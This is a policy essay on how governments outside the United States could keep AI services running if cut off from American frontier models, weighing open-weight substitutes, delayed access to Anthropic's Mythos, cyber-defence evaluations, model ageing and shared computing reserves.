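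Suppose that one such server can handle 100 requests at once, and that 5 per cent of a government's 500,000 officials are using the model at the busiest moment. The government then needs 250 servers, or 2,000 chips, to handle 25,000 requests at once. That is about 7 per cent of the 27,500 Nvidia chips that the Japanese industrial AI project Noetra plans to install, according to Brookings. If officials also used AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, the number of requests might be ten times as high. The government would then need 20,000 chips, nearly three-quarters of the number Noetra plans to install.

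A government that relied heavily on agents would probably have to ration them during a cut-off, perhaps keeping them for hospitals and network security. It would also have to check who owned the servers. If a ministry ran an open-weight model in an American company's data centre, the model's developer could not cut off access, but the American government could do so by restricting cloud services.

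### How far behind the substitutes are

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier vary with the test. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models released since January had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its Capabilities Index. Eight points is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An American government evaluation put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

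The gap is clearest in cyber operations. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own cyber index.

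How well Kimi K3 can replace an American model depends on the task. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of designing web pages and apps, and Axios announced that the American lead had gone. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber work. A government could therefore switch to Kimi K3 for much of its programming with little loss, but its security team would immediately notice the weaker performance.

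Most of the best substitutes are Chinese. In July 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) found credible Western open-weight models, but none as capable as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. A downloaded model is safer than a Chinese online service because the developer can't change it or switch it off. But a government may not want to use a Chinese model on its power grid, and it can't be sure that Chinese companies will keep releasing their best models.

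Europe's main alternative is Mistral, which still develops its own models but has also started hosting other companies' models. Brookings points out that it increasingly relies on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for money and customers. South Korean developers added four models to Epoch AI's list of notable models in the first half of 2026, though Brookings does not rate them as equal to the best American and Chinese ones. RUSI counts Google DeepMind, which is based in Britain, among the country's strengths in AI, but DeepMind belongs to an American company and would have to obey an American order.

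### The scramble for Mythos

In 2026 many governments worried that attackers would soon have something like Anthropic's Mythos.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Nearly all of the organisations named were American, and governments elsewhere feared that their banks and power companies would remain exposed. Britain held talks on supervised access for its companies, especially in finance, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026).

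The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that in late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to more than double the number of organisations with access to the model, to 120. Officials worried about misuse, and that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more users without slowing the service for federal agencies. Foreign users may therefore be refused access even when nobody considers them a security risk, because the American government expects to be served first.

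In early June, after weeks of talks, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the offer was withdrawn within days because of the export order (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Some early users, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to a preview version, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). On 26 June Washington allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted organisations, all American.

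ENISA began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, three months after the first selected partners had received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Nine days earlier, Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners.

Britain did better because its AI Security Institute had something to offer. The institute had been measuring the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, and it tested Mythos Preview in April. The model solved 73 per cent of expert-level challenges. No model could solve any challenges at that level before April 2025. The institute also ran it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in three of ten attempts and got through an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6,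 averaged 16.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also notes that the simulated network had no human defenders and few defensive tools, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests showed that Mythos could take over small, poorly defended networks once it was inside them, but they did not show whether it could defeat a well-defended one. The findings were still useful to governments without access to Mythos, because they showed which of their systems were in most danger.

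This expertise did not guarantee continued access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, although comparable American bodies had received it. It was reportedly the first major model the institute had missed. Keegan McBride, who had co-written the latency proposal, responded that any British strategy relying on the institute for more than two years was "unserious". One missed model is weak evidence for that, especially as the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, but the institute had no legal right to see either model.

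### Can a weaker model defend against a stronger one?

A defender can isolate its systems, keep backups and read its own source code. It can also repair a flaw permanently, after which the attacker has to find a new one.

Much weaker models could detect some of the flaws that made Mythos famous. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight far smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major discovery. Detecting a flaw that somebody has already found is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, but the result suggests that defenders could do much of the work with models they already have.

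They could also make up for a weaker model by using it more. In the British tests, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 for each task that both models could reliably solve, and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A defender could run GLM-5.2 five times for about the price of two runs of Opus 4.6. Suppose the stronger model finds a particular flaw in 30 per cent of its attempts and the weaker one in 15 per cent. If the attempts are independent, two with the stronger model have a 51 per cent chance of finding the flaw, and five with the weaker one have a 56 per cent chance.

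Repeated attempts don't help if the weaker model can't find the flaw at all. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Either way, a defender using it would have had no warning of what a better model could do in the remaining 21 steps.

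The best real example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a security test attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself and fended off the attack, though with considerable effort, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This shows that an open-weight model can help defend against stronger ones. But Hugging Face has many AI experts, and a local hospital would not have managed as well. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* similarly argues that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can.

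For many organisations the bigger problem is how slowly they install fixes. Software developers often publish a fix before users receive the update that contains it, and an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A better model would not have protected a user who was still waiting for the update. This supports the British institute's advice to install updates quickly, limit who can use each system and keep good records of activity.

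Access to the strongest model matters most because it gives defenders early warning. The British institute describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers can download an equally good model. If the lag is four to seven months and ENISA received Mythos 5 three months late, Europe had one to four months left to prepare. It may have had longer, because the institute warned that open-weight models might not match a jump as large as Mythos so quickly. Europe would have had no preparation time against a hostile government that already had its own frontier model.

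### The problem of ageing

A latent AI capability, such as a stored model, can become inadequate much faster than a nuclear one, at least for tasks in which it has to compete with newer models. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, and Japan's plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now.

Cyber operations are the worst case. The British institute measures the length of task a model can complete reliably, based on how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. After a year, the best model would manage tasks nearly three times as long at the earlier pace and nearly six times as long at the newer one.

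Ward-Jackson and McBride sensibly reply that Europe should prioritise maintaining the ability to adapt models over storing any particular model. A team that has switched its ministry from one open-weight model to the next every few months can do so again in a crisis. A model's age also matters less for tasks with a fixed standard, such as summarising medical records.

The reply assumes that somebody will keep releasing good open-weight models, which American chip controls could make less certain. Brookings notes that in 2025 the United States required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chips to China, though it later reversed the decision. If similar controls left Chinese developers short of chips, they might release new models less often.

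A slower release schedule would hurt the countries that rely on these models as a fallback. Suppose each new open-weight model starts eight points behind the frontier, which according to Epoch AI has been rising by 14 points a year. The gap would grow to 15 points before the next model arrives if releases are six months apart, and to 22 if they are a year apart. American chip controls aimed at China could therefore leave European hospitals and ministries with older substitutes and make them more dependent on American models.

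Europe could insure against this by paying Mistral or another developer to keep an open-weight model reasonably up to date. The model would probably be worse than the best Chinese model in most years, but it would be useful in years when no good Chinese model was available.

### Deployment first, hedging and pooling

RUSI's commentary on Britain and Canada would spend the money on putting AI to work. It proposes a partnership with five parts:

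- a joint fund for military AI that is ready to use;
- shared purchasing and technical standards;
- joint safety testing;
- joint military trials and war games;
- exchanges of skilled staff.

None of these would replace a model that a foreign government had withdrawn. Rapid deployment would make the loss worse, since a hospital that has reorganised its work around an American model would be disrupted more than one that never adopted it. But the two aims are compatible if governments require every AI system they buy to work with at least two models, one of which they can run themselves. This would add some cost to each contract and create the habit of switching that Ward-Jackson and McBride want.

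Chatham House sets out four broader strategies. A country can specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align with one of the two leaders, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Specialising brings income and perhaps bargaining power, but it does not keep a tax office running after access is cut off. Alignment did not protect America's allies in June. Hedging gives the most direct protection if one of the models runs on the country's own computers, because a government that subscribed to one American and one Chinese online service could lose both in the same crisis.

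Sharing sovereignty could make the hardware affordable. Brookings proposes that European countries, Japan and South Korea share large training runs, computing centres and datasets, while each keeps control of how it uses them. Members would receive access in proportion to their contributions, and a large majority could overrule a single objector. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had money, customers and clear responsibility for building aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that produced years of technical standards but no rival to the American companies. It also suggests funding the plan through ordinary government purchasing. Public authorities in the EU spend about 2 trillion euros a year on purchases, so 1 per cent would be 20 billion euros, twice the public money on offer for the EU's AI gigafactories.

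But pooling would take time. Brookings does not expect the first gigafactories to operate until about mid-2028, and Noetra's robotics model is due around 2030. Until then, the group could stockpile chips and keep open-weight models ready on its members' existing computers.

A shared reserve could also fall short if all its members needed it at once. Ten countries can share a computing centre big enough for two of them if their emergencies come at different times, but an American export order like the one in June would affect all ten together. They would need either a much larger centre or an agreement, made in advance, on whose hospitals would get access first.
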